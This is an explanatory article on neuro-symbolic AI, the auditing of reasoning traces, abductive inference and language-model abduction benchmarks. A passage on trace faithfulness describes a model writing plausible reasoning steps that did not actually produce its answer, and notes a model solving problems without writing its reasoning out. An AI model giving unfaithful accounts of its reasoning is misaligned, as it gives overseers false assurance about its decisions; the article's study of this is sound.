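# Neuro-symbolic and abductive reasoning: how the systems work, how far their answers can be audited, and their record in mathematics and medicine

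## Rules, neural networks and what makes an answer auditable

Neuro-symbolic systems combine two older kinds of artificial intelligence: a neural network, which learns from examples, and a program that works on explicit symbols, such as rules, formulas or proofs, whose meaning people have fixed in advance. Researchers define the term differently. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neuro-symbolic only if symbols with a well-defined meaning take a direct part in its learning or inference. By that definition, a chatbot that merely looks up documents before it answers does not qualify, nor does one that writes out its reasoning in plain English.

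Symbolic systems and neural networks have roughly opposite strengths. Early AI programs were mostly symbolic, and a person could trace their chains of inference, but they coped badly with complex and noisy surroundings, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recount in *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list the obstacles for symbolic systems: knowledge is incomplete in almost every field, few statements about the world hold without exception, and logic alone handles images and sound poorly. Neural networks learn directly from images, sound and text, but what they learn is hard to interpret.

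That matters when someone is responsible for the result. *5.5 Knowledge-Level Debugging*, part of an online AI textbook at artint.info, points out that a doctor is legally responsible for a treatment even when a program suggested the diagnosis, so the program must be able to justify the diagnosis. An answer is auditable when someone other than the system that gave it can check its steps, its premises and its link to the original question. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, argue that existing governance standards mostly don't cover this kind of checking. An auditor can confirm that a company has a risk-management process and still not know whether any particular decision was correct.

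### A rule base and the record it leaves

A rule base is the explicit set of facts and if-then rules from which a symbolic program reasons. The one below is a cut-down version of a wiring example in artint.info's *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*. It has three rules:

1. Lamp L2 is on if L2 is a light, L2 has power and L2 works.
2. L2 has power if wire W4 is live.
3. W4 is live if wire W3 is live and switch S3 is up.

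It also has four facts: L2 is a light, L2 works, W3 is live, and S3 is up. In logical notation, a rule has the form h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ, which means "h if a₁ and … and aₘ". A fact is a rule with no conditions. A rule is false only when all its conditions hold and its conclusion does not.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies any rule whose conditions the program has already established. At first only Rule 3 qualifies, so the program adds "W4 is live". That satisfies Rule 2, so the program adds "L2 has power", which meets the remaining condition of Rule 1. The program then adds "L2 is on" and stops because no more rules apply. It always stops eventually, because it uses each rule at most once.

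Backward chaining starts from the question. The program keeps a list of statements it still has to prove, which at first holds only "L2 is on". That statement is the conclusion of Rule 1, so the program replaces it with Rule 1's three conditions. Two of these are facts, so the program removes them. It then uses Rule 2 to replace "L2 has power" with "W4 is live", and Rule 3 to replace that with "W3 is live" and "S3 is up". Both are facts, so the program removes them too, and the answer is yes because the list is empty.

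Forward chaining derives everything that follows from the rule base, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Backward chaining uses only rules that could help answer the question, but it may have to try several rules with the same conclusion before one succeeds. Without a safeguard, it can also loop forever on a pair of rules such as "A if B" and "B if A".

Either way, the run leaves a derivation:

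| Step | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W4 is live | Rule 3, with the facts "W3 is live" and "S3 is up" |
| 2 | L2 has power | Rule 2, with step 1 |
| 3 | L2 is on | Rule 1, with step 2 and the facts "L2 is a light" and "L2 works" |

In artint.info's *5.4 Knowledge Representation Issues*, a user traces such a derivation back from its conclusion by typing "how". The program returns the rule it used for the lamp. Typing "how 2" then returns the rule behind the second condition, and the user can continue until they reach a fact that somebody entered. The user doesn't need to know anything about the proof procedure.

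Every line of the table is a deduction, an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. If L2 has power whenever W4 is live, and W4 is live, then L2 has power. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule. Someone who has put S3 up on fifty evenings and seen L2 come on each time may infer that L2 always comes on when S3 is up. This inference is sensible, but it can still fail on the fifty-first evening if the bulb has burned out.

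### What a neural network does instead

Neural networks also learn from cases, but they do not store what they learn as rules. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a transformed result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A language model is a network of this kind that predicts text. When asked about the lamp, it converts the words into numbers, runs them through its layers and outputs the next piece of text, then repeats the process. No step in this process corresponds to looking up Rule 3. Stan and colleagues explain that the network's behaviour depends on many weights at once, and that the many layers let small changes interact in complicated ways. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* shows how unfamiliar a network's methods can be. To add 6 and 8, a network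 computes several remainders in parallel (the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5, 4 modulo 10, and so on) and combines them. An engineer could save every number from such a run, but none of the entries would be a premise or a step that a reader could call true or false.

Researchers have tried to recover a more readable account of a network's computation. Circuit tracing, a method published in the AI company Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, follows a computation step by step, but the steps are those of a "replacement model" whose parts approximate those of the original. In December 2026 Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described how Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards nearer-term safety work. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.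 Cammarata is more optimistic, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that holds up, networks would be much easier to study, but someone would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce a given answer before a run of the network could be read as a derivation.

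### Four checks on an answer

Systems of all kinds can present a reasoning trace, the recorded steps they offer as their route to an answer. An auditor has to check whether each step is valid, whether the premises are true, whether the symbols match the meaning of the question, and whether the trace actually produced the answer. These checks are easy to confuse, and the lamp example shows how a trace can pass one and fail another.

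Validity depends only on the steps. Someone who sees L2 shining and deduces from the three rules that S3 must be up has made an invalid step, even if S3 is up, because the rules describe one way for W4 to become live and do not exclude others. The inference may still be reasonable as a guess at what would explain the light. Such a guess is abduction, which has its own standards. A program can check validity mechanically, however long the derivation, without any information about lamps.

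A valid derivation can still reach a false answer if one of its premises is false. Suppose the person who typed in Rule 3 named the wrong switch, and W4 really depends on S1, which is down. The program still derives "L2 is on" by valid steps, but the lamp is dark. Since valid steps cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, some rule or fact used in the derivation must be false, and artint.info gives a procedure for finding it. The auditor takes the rule that produced the false statement and checks whether each of its conditions is true in the building. L2 is a light and it works, but it has no power, so the auditor moves on to Rule 2. W4 is not live, so the auditor moves on to Rule 3. W3 is live and S3 is up, but W4 is dead, so Rule 3 is false. The search only requires someone who can answer true-or-false questions about the wiring.

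However, it starts from an answer that somebody already knows to be false. When nobody knows whether the answer is false, the auditor has to examine every rule and fact in the derivation, which lists them but gives no grounds for believing them. The explanations given by MYCIN, an early medical program, had this limit. They consisted entirely of its rules and goals, according to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, and the program could not justify the rules.

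The computer "does not know the meaning of these names", according to artint.info, and "L2" is only a label. Suppose a caretaker asks whether the hall light is on, and whoever enters the question takes the hall light to be L2 when it is really L1. The program can show by valid steps from true premises that L2 is on while the hall is dark. Rereading the derivation will not expose the mistake, which was made before the derivation began. The answer "no" can also be misread. If nobody has entered the position of S3, the program answers "no" when asked whether L2 is on, which means only that the rule base does not settle the matter, not that the lamp is off.

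A machine can check a trace's validity unaided, but people have to judge its truth and meaning, so the form of the trace matters. Stan and colleagues warn that an explanation is not comprehensible merely because it is symbolic. Comprehensibility depends largely on how many conditions a rule has, how deep the chain goes and how well the author chose the names. People can easily audit a three-line derivation, but they may be unable to tell whether the premises of a thirty-thousand-line one are true, even if it passes every mechanical test.

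The remaining check is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that its steps produced the answer. The rule program's trace almost certainly is, because the derivation is the log of its run. A language model given the same rules, facts and question may output "yes", followed by the three steps in the table, with true premises, valid inferences and the right lamp. But it might have answered "yes" mainly because most puzzles of this shape in its training text have that answer. In that case it could answer "yes" just as fluently for a building in which S3 is down. Guo and colleagues require that an explanation reflect the computation the model actually performed. They fault two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, because both explain a prediction afterwards by fitting a simpler model around it. How often language models' written reasoning is faithful has to be measured by experiment, and the rate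 may be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on what the auditor uses it for. If the three steps pass the checks on validity, premises and meaning, then L2 is on, however the model arrived at its "yes". Mathematicians can likewise accept a proof without knowing how its author found it. In medicine the premises are often uncertain and the rules have exceptions, so the written steps seldom settle the answer. The auditor then needs the trace to show what the system took into account, and an unfaithful one gives false assurance about how the system will handle the next patient.

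### Four ways of combining the parts

Mättas and colleagues sort neuro-symbolic systems into nine patterns, while Stan and colleagues divide 273 studies by whether the symbols come in after training, during training or as part of the running system. For auditing, it is more useful to sort the systems by which of four main jobs the neural network does.

The network can supply facts to the rules. Given a camera image of the switch, the network outputs "S3 is up" with some probability, and the rules use that fact to derive an answer. Belle and Marcus give the example of DeepProbLog, which admits the outputs of networks into probabilistic logic programs. An auditor can still follow the derivation in such a system, but it now depends on the network's interpretation of an image, which has no derivation to inspect.

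Rules can instead help to train the network. The semantic loss method, for example, adds a penalty during training for outputs that break a rule. The rules may not be used after training, in which case the network's answers come with no derivation. Belle and Marcus add that the trained network's outputs may still break the rules. They also point out that this arrangement is not clearly distinct from the previous one, since DeepProbLog's rules shape the training of its network in much the same way.

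A language model can translate a question from ordinary language for a solver, a program that mechanically decides whether logical statements are consistent or what follows from them. Logic-LM works this way. The solver's steps are as dependable as the rule program's, so most of the risk is in the translation, where the model can mistake one lamp for another, as the caretaker's colleague did.

Finally, the network can make suggestions and a checker can verify them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a deduction engine to prove theorems in geometry. Its AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which lets people write mathematics in a form that a machine can check step by step. A bad suggestion from the network wastes time, but a correct checker will reject it, and nobody needs to know how the network found a good one. However, the checker cannot establish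 whether the formal statement that was proved is the one the mathematician had in mind.

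## Abduction: reasoning from findings to explanations

To guess that switch S3 is up because lamp L2 is shining is abduction, which goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word, compared this kind of inference with the other two by rearranging a rule, a case and a result. His example was a bag of beans:

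| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The bag holds only white beans (rule). This handful came out of the bag (case). | This handful is white (result). |
| Induction | This handful came out of the bag (case). It is white (result). | The bag holds only white beans (rule). |
| Abduction | The bag holds only white beans (rule). This handful is white (result). | This handful came out of the bag (case). |

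Only the deduction is guaranteed to be true if its premises are true. The induction could be wrong because the bag may hold a black bean that nobody has drawn yet, and the abduction could be wrong because the white beans on the table may have come from a different bag.

In 1878 Peirce called the third pattern "hypothesis". In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he renamed it abduction, and admitted that his preoccupation with induction had once made him forget what was distinctive about abduction. His later formula has two premises: someone has observed a surprising fact, C, and C would be unsurprising if a hypothesis, A, were correct. The conclusion is only that A is worth suspecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains that Peirce relied on deduction to derive testable consequences from the hypothesis, and on induction to reach a verdict on it. The philosopher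 Harry Frankfurt later noticed that A already appears in the second premise, so anyone using the formula must have thought of A beforehand. The formula therefore doesn't produce hypotheses, though it may help people decide which ones deserve a test.

Most philosophers now use "abduction" for the bolder step of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Gilbert Harman called this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The two meanings still cause confusion. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, found that some AI researchers use the word for inventing an explanation and others for choosing one from a list. They follow the philosopher Peter Lipton in treating generation and selection as two stages of one process. The stages can fail separately. If a fuse has blown and a mechanic never considers it, they won't find the fault,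 however well they rank the other possibilities.

### When a hypothesis counts as an explanation

For a program, the definition has to be exact. Let T be a theory (the rules and known facts), O the observations, and A the set of hypotheses that the program may assume. An explanation is a set Δ, drawn from A, such that

- T ∪ Δ entails O, so that the observations follow from the theory and the assumptions together, and
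- T ∪ Δ is consistent, so that the assumptions do not contradict the theory.

*User Guided Abductive Proof Generation for Answer Set Programming Queries (Extended Version)* (2022) uses essentially this definition. The second condition is needed because every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a Δ that contradicted the program would explain any observation. Δ is limited to A because otherwise the program could "explain" the observations by assuming them. Most versions also require that Δ contain no unnecessary assumptions.

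A driver turns the key in an automatic car, and the engine stays silent. The interior light also stays dark when the door opens. In the theory, a silent engine has five possible causes: a flat battery, a blown main fuse, a failed starter motor, a gear lever out of Park, and an anti-theft system that rejects the key. A dark interior light has three: a flat battery, a blown main fuse, and a light that is switched off. A set of assumptions has to account for both findings.

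Suppose a garage tested the battery an hour ago and found it fully charged, and T contains the constraint that a battery which has just passed a test is not flat. The obvious explanation, a flat battery, now contradicts T. Four explanations remain. Either the main fuse has blown, or the light is switched off and one of the three other engine faults is present.

A hypothesis can meet the definition without being an explanation in the ordinary sense. If T contained the true rule "if a breakdown truck is towing the car, the engine is silent", the program could return the towing as an explanation for the silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that hardly any philosopher of science still thinks entailment is enough for explanation. The logic does not require rules to go from causes to effects, so whoever writes the theory has to ensure that they do.

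### Ranking the candidates

The definition does not rank the four explanations. The simplest criterion is to prefer the one with the fewest assumptions. Another, used in *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization*, is to give every assumption a penalty and prefer the lowest total. A person has to choose what the penalties measure. In this example, they are the minutes needed to check each assumption: 40 for the starter, 20 for the fuse, 5 for the key, and 1 each for the lever and the light switch.

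The third criterion is posterior probability, the probability of an explanation once the observations are in. Suppose that on any given morning the probability is 0.01 for a failed starter, 0.003 for a rejected key, 0.002 for a lever out of Park, 0.001 for a blown fuse and 0.2 for a switched-off light, and that these events are independent. By Bayes' rule,

P(Δ | O) = P(O | Δ) × P(Δ) / P(O).

Each explanation entails the observations, so P(O | Δ) is 1 and the explanations can be ranked by their prior probability P(Δ) alone. P(O), the probability of getting both findings from any of the listed causes, is about 0.004.

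| Explanation | Assumptions | Minutes to check | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse blown | **1** | 20 | 0.0010 | 25% |
| Starter failed, light switched off | 2 | 41 | 0.0020 | **50%** |
| Key rejected, light switched off | 2 | 6 | 0.0006 | 15% |
| Lever out of Park, light switched off | 2 | **2** | 0.0004 | 10% |

The best explanation depends on the criterion. The fuse requires the fewest assumptions, and the lever takes the least time to check. The starter is the most probable explanation, even though it requires a second, unrelated assumption, because switched-off lights are common and blown main fuses are rare.

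People seem prone to getting such cases wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo showed that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. Adding an assumption to a set can never make the set more probable, so a program can drop superfluous assumptions without making its explanation less probable. But this principle only compares a set with a larger set that contains it, so it doesn't apply when comparing the fuse with the starter and the light.

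If the cost of each assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, the explanation with the lowest total cost is also the one with the highest prior probability. In base 10, the fuse then costs 3.0 and the starter with the light costs 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7, so the starter with the light is again the preferred explanation. Costs don't always represent probabilities, so an auditor needs to know what they measure in a given program. A program that minimises checking time gives sensible advice about where to look first but is a bad guide to which part to order.

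Other schemes reward explanations that connect findings. *Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming* (2015) includes a "coherence" criterion, which adds a one-point penalty for every pair of observations that no shared assumption or intermediate step connects. In its version of weighted abduction, each observation starts with a cost of 100, and tracing a cost c back through a rule with n conditions gives each condition a cost of 1.2 × c / n. The fuse explains both findings through single-condition rules, so its cost of 120 is counted only once. The starter and the light cost 120 each, for a total of 240, which is more than the 200 for leaving both findings unexplained. The scheme strongly favors common causes, which suits interpreting a story better than diagnosing an old car with several faults.

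A breakdown service can estimate the probabilities by counting past cases, but nobody can do that for a new scientific theory. Lipton proposed letting a theory's explanatory merits guide its prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear how that advice would work in practice, since the usual Bayesian rules already allow any coherent choice of priors.

### How a program searches

Abductive logic programming extends the backward chaining used to answer the question about the lamp. *The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints* (2009) describes an abductive logic program as a triple ⟨P, A, IC⟩, where P is the set of rules, A is the kinds of statement the program may assume, and IC is the set of integrity constraints that every explanation must satisfy.

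The program starts with two things to prove, "the engine is silent" and "the light is dark". It replaces the first with one of its possible causes, "the battery is flat". No rule or fact proves this, so an ordinary logic program would abandon the branch. The abductive program is allowed to assume it, so it adds the statement to Δ and then, as *A Comparison of Logic Programming Approaches* describes, checks whether it contradicts the constraints. It does, because of the garage's test, so the program withdraws the assumption and instead assumes that the fuse is blown, which passes the check. The program then turns to "the light is dark", finds that the blown fuse explains this too, and returns Δ = {fuse blown}. If the user asks for another explanation, it goes back to the last point where it had a choice.

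In answer set programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like, and a solver looks for "answer sets", also called stable models. Roughly, these are collections of statements in which the rules support every statement and nothing violates a constraint. For abduction, the programmer lets the solver include or leave out each hypothesis. The car example has six hypotheses, counting the battery, so there are 64 combinations. The battery constraint removes 32, and the requirement to account for both findings removes another 9, leaving 23. Only four of these contain no unnecessary hypotheses. The solver rarely has to try every combination, because once a partial choice breaks a constraint, it can discard every combination that includes that choice. To rank the rest, the programmer adds weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty, and the solver minimises the total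 penalty.

In *User Guided Abductive Proof Generation*, users can also steer the search by supplying extra facts and forbidding particular assumptions. For example, a driver who can see that the lever is in Park would forbid the assumption that it isn't.

Rules with exceptions, such as "the light comes on unless someone has switched it off", can give a program several answer sets for the same assumptions. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* accepts a set of assumptions Δ as an explanation if the observations hold in at least one of these answer sets. This standard is weaker than entailment. The assumptions allow the observations but may not guarantee them, so an auditor who expects a guarantee will read too much into the result.

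### Why the best explanation can be hard to find

Six hypotheses give 64 combinations, and 60 give more than 10¹⁸. Whether a program can avoid searching them all depends on how the hypotheses interact, which Bylander, Allemang, Tanner and Josephson analyze in *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (reproduced in Chandrasekaran, 1991, *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Problem Solving*). Many of their results show that a problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

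When adding a hypothesis never "un-explains" a finding, a quick procedure can find an explanation if there is one. It first assumes every hypothesis and checks that together they account for all the findings. It then goes through the hypotheses one at a time and drops each one if the remaining hypotheses still account for every finding. In the car example, with the battery already excluded, the procedure can go from the least to the most probable hypothesis. It drops the fuse, the lever and the key. It keeps the starter because nothing else left explains the engine, and the light switch because nothing else left explains the light.

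Difficulties arise when hypotheses interfere with each other:

| How the hypotheses interact | Finding any explanation | Finding a best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one never removes an explained finding | Fast | Fast if all differ in plausibility, otherwise NP-hard |
| Some pairs exclude each other | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some cancel the effects of others | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An explanation is "best" in this table if no other explanation beats it. One explanation beats another if it is no larger and its members, matched one to one with members of the other, are at least as plausible, provided it is also smaller or more plausible in at least one match. The fuse and the starter pair are both best, since the fuse is a smaller explanation but a less plausible hypothesis than either the starter or the light switch. The quick procedure returns only the starter pair, without indicating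 that the fuse is also best. Bylander and colleagues proved that determining whether there is more than one best explanation is NP-complete, even in the easy class.

With simple if-then rules, anyone auditing an answer can run the rules forward from a proposed Δ and confirm within moments that Δ accounts for the findings. Confirming that no better explanation exists may take as long as the original search, or longer.

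Eiter and Gottlob showed in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (1995) that deciding whether an explanation exists is NP-complete when the propositional theory consists of simple if-then rules. If the theory may contain any propositional formula, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that researchers believe to be harder still. Even checking a proposed Δ is then hard, because it requires establishing both that the assumptions are consistent and that the observations follow. In *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* (2005), Nordh and Zanuttini looked for restricted languages that avoid this difficulty. If P ≠ NP, as almost everyone believes, the only ones with a fast general method are those whose constraints can express little more than that two propositions have the same or opposite truth values.

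These results describe worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Bylander and colleagues discuss RED, a program that identifies which antibodies, out of about 60 subtypes, are in a blood sample. RED's task belongs to a hard class of problems because some antibodies exclude each other, but the laboratory results rule out most antibodies before the search begins, and the right answer seldom contains more than a few. Knowledge that eliminates hypotheses makes the search easier, whereas more knowledge about which hypotheses exclude each other can make it harder. Changing the representation does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. A neural network may propose a good explanation quickly, but it can't generally guarantee that the explanation is the best.

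### What abduction adds, and what it gives up

Unlike deduction, abduction can reach conclusions that go beyond its premises. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction also assumed that there were no further planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed that there was one, and astronomers soon found Neptune. A program with a fixed list A is more limited. It can combine assumptions in a way that nobody has considered, but somebody must have put each of them on the list.

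*Abduction as Deductive Saturation* treats abduction as a search for the missing premise that would complete a deduction. If a caretaker argues that L2 must be on because S3 is up, the missing premises include "wire W3 is live". An electrician can test that premise once someone has written it down.

It also gives a reason to choose one test over another. In the car example, the most informative quick check is the light switch, which takes a minute. If the switch is on, the fuse is the only listed explanation left. If it is off, the probability that the fuse is at fault falls from 25% to about 6%, and the probability for the starter rises from 50% to about 63%.

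Abductive conclusions are uncertain, and new evidence can overturn them, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever else comes to light. Before the driver mentioned the garage's test, a flat battery was by far the best explanation, with a posterior probability of nearly 90% if the battery is flat on one morning in 33. The test result reduced that probability to zero, although none of the earlier facts had changed. An abductive answer therefore needs a record of the evidence behind it and, ideally, of the evidence that was unavailable at the time.

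### The best of a bad lot

Suppose the real fault is a loose battery cable, which is not in A. Once the driver finds the light switch on, the program gives the fuse as the certain cause, because no other listed cause accounts for both findings. This answer is wrong even though every step of the reasoning is correct.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this into a general objection in 1989. Inference to the best explanation picks the best of the hypotheses people have thought of, and if these are all false, it picks "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, stresses that the objection stands even if the best of all possible explanations is usually true, because reasoners would still need a further premise connecting that explanation to the few they have considered.

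In 1859, for example, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury, to explain why Mercury's orbit differed slightly from predictions. He had reasoned the same way about Neptune, but this planet did not exist. The correct explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody could have included among the candidate explanations before 1915.

Lipton's work suggests one solution, adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses so that the list covers every possibility and must include the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a hypothesis usually predicts nothing definite, which makes it nearly impossible to rank. For example, an astronomer in 1859 could have predicted very little from the hypothesis "something else is disturbing Mercury".

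The reply works better for cars. Suppose a garage's records show that unlisted faults produce both findings with a probability of 0.004 on a given morning. When the light switch turns out to be on, the fuse is then only 20% likely to be the cause, instead of certain. But the calculation relies on many similar cases in which somebody eventually found the true cause.

Alan Musgrave and Lipton both proposed the stricter rule that the best explanation should be accepted only if it is also good enough in its own right. That would block some of the worst inferences, but nobody has a general test of "good enough". A program could at least flag a best explanation that was very improbable to begin with, as the fuse was at one in a thousand, though it would sometimes flag a rare fault that really was present.

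Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion. Under his rule, we can infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. This avoids the objection but leaves the driver unsure whether to buy a fuse.

Lipton also argued against the objection using its own assumption that scientists can rank their hypotheses reliably. The objection doubts only that the true hypothesis is among those ranked. But reliable ranking depends on background theories that are roughly true, and scientists chose those theories from earlier lists. If the ranking is reliable, some of those lists must have included roughly true theories. This argument has some force for a mature science, but much less for a list that one engineer wrote recently. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation, and offers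 a version that he thinks survives it.

Even if a version of the rule survives, the driver still has to check the fuse. The check takes twenty minutes and shows that the fuse is intact. With that fact added to T, no set of assumptions from A accounts for both findings, so the program returns no explanation, which is the first sign in its output that something is missing from the list.

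## How well language models find and choose explanations

In the car example, someone had to write the list of faults, and the program could not consider any others. Many newer systems use a language model to generate hypotheses instead. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes descriptions of loose battery cables and thousands of other faults, but the model may still fail to propose the right one, or propose it and then choose another.

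### What AbductionBench measures

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 existing datasets into one test. The tasks come from ten fields, including everyday events, detective stories, formal logic, medical diagnosis and computer failures. In some tasks the model chooses from a list of hypotheses, and in others it writes its own.

In one item from ART, a dataset of everyday stories, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model has to choose whether, in between, they went cycling at a lake or had no time to do anything. The paper prints answers from two models, and both chose cycling. In ART's generation version, the model sees only the first and last events and writes the missing one.

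In 21 of the datasets, the model receives all the evidence at once. In AthenaBench, it receives evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names the suspected group after each. In the remaining five datasets, the model has to request evidence. In VivaBench, for example, it questions another language model that plays the patient or examiner, and any finding it doesn't ask about stays hidden.

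A program marks the multiple-choice answers and some of the logic tasks. A language model marks most free-form answers right or wrong by comparing each with a reference explanation. The researchers checked samples of these marks by hand but did not measure how often the marking was wrong.

These are the scores when models answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning:

| Task | Evidence | Strongest model | Weakest model |
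|---|---|---|---|
| ART: choose the missing event | All at once | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 94% | Qwen-3.5-2B, 65% |
| MedCaseReasoning: name the diagnosis | All at once | GPT-5.6-Luna, 62% | Qwen-3.5-2B, 8% |
| AthenaBench: name the attacker | In instalments | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 44% | Qwen-3.5-2B, 0% |
| VivaBench: name the diagnosis | On request | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 58% | Qwen-3.5-2B, 8% |
| DDXPlus: choose the diagnosis | On request | Gemma-4-E2B, 44% | Qwen-3.5-2B, 18% |
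| Cloud-OpsBench: find the fault and the faulty component | On request | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 10% | Four models, 0% |

The eight language models tested do not include the strongest ones available in late 2026. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning off or at a minimum whenever evidence arrived in instalments or on request, so the lower rows probably understate what current models can do. Each task has only 50 items, and Gemma-4-E2B's surprising lead on DDXPlus is only one patient.

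Even so, the models opened with a question or test that the judge considered relevant in only 35% of the interactive cases. They reached the correct answer in 39.7% of those cases and 16.6% of the rest. The good first question may not have caused the difference, since a model that understands a case is likely to both ask and answer better.

### Failing to propose and failing to choose

DDXPlus gives the clearest comparison between generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Salimi and colleagues tested models on both tasks for their April 2026 survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*. GPT-5.4 had the right disease in its top three for 98.7% of patients when it ranked a supplied list, but for only 63.0% when it had to name the diseases itself.

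Language models generate some badly formed hypotheses. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) lists common errors, such as reversing a rule, so that "all cats are mammals" becomes "all mammals are cats". Models also offered the observation itself as a hypothesis, which is technically valid but explains nothing else.

Models can also produce good hypotheses but too few different ones. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with puzzles whose valid explanations can all be listed. In one, the model sees from above which squares of a grid hold blocks and must propose the height of each stack. If four squares are occupied and a stack can be up to three blocks high, 3⁴ = 81 arrangements fit the view. *HypoSpace* measures validity (the share of proposals that fit), uniqueness (the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal) and recovery (the share of all valid explanations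 that the model finds).

High validity can hide very low recovery. Suppose every proposal fits, but K favourite explanations together have a probability α of coming up on each try. The expected number of different explanations after N tries is then at most

K + N(1 − α).

With four favourites and α = 0.95, 81 tries yield at most about eight of the 81 arrangements. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. As the number of valid explanations grew, validity often stayed high while recovery fell. Repeating the question to such a model is therefore a slow way to find more possible causes.

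Other failures happen after a model has thought of the right hypothesis. In one AbductionBench mystery, a customer is stabbed in a department store fitting room. A salesman saw him alive at 10:36 and found him dead at 11:10. Justin Tanner entered the fitting room at 10:45 and had left the department by 11:04. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna called Justin "a likely suspect" and proposed checking security footage that it had no way of getting. It then named Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting room before 10:36. This answer scores zero, the same as if the model had never thought of Justin. However, the written reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

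A system that chooses explanations well for short stories may do poorly on long ones. Jev, a commercial system that outputs a choice with probabilities instead of text, scored 86.7% on the short stories in ART but only 36.0% on the longer mysteries in True Detective. On True Detective, the best language model scored 73.3%, the average human solver gets 47%, and the best human solvers get more than 80%.

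Models also tend to keep their first choice. In 78.5% of the AthenaBench runs, the model named the same attacker after every instalment. Only 7 of 400 runs changed from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 changed from right to wrong. This is a serious weakness in abductive reasoning, where new evidence can overturn a conclusion at any time, but it might be smaller with built-in reasoning switched on.

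### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies for their survey. Median accuracy was 80.0% on deductive tasks, 42.5% on abductive tasks and 28.8% on inductive tasks. Models that did well at deduction often did badly at abduction. But the medians mix different datasets, models and prompts, so they partly reflect how hard each set of questions was. An earlier survey had concluded that abduction was the easiest of the three for language models.

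*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) made a more closely matched comparison by testing both kinds of inference with syllogisms, short arguments like Peirce's about the beans. As with the medians, models did worse at abduction than at deduction. In both, they showed belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

### Keeping the hypotheses in a graph

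In *Graph of States*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent some of these failures by recording the investigation in a graph, separate from the language model's running text. GPT-5.1 plays a lead investigator and several specialists. The graph holds the symptoms, evidence and hypotheses, with links showing which evidence supports or refutes which hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a confidence score and a level, from general to specific.

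One investigation began with several alerts from a computer and went as follows:

1. The lead investigator proposed some general hypotheses. The system focused on the one with the highest confidence, that the file system had become read-only.
2. A Linux specialist inspected the machine. It confirmed that the file system was read-only and found log entries reporting corrupted metadata, the file system's records about its own contents.
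3. The lead investigator added this evidence to the graph and raised the hypothesis's confidence.
4. Fixed rules decided what to do next. The system may move to a more specific level only if the leading hypothesis is ahead of the runner-up by a set margin and has enough pieces of supporting evidence.
5. The hypothesis met both conditions, so the system looked for a more specific cause and reported the corrupted metadata.

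If new evidence had meant that a general hypothesis no longer ranked first at its level, the system would have gone back to that level and deleted everything below it. This rule is meant to counter the habit of sticking with a first guess.

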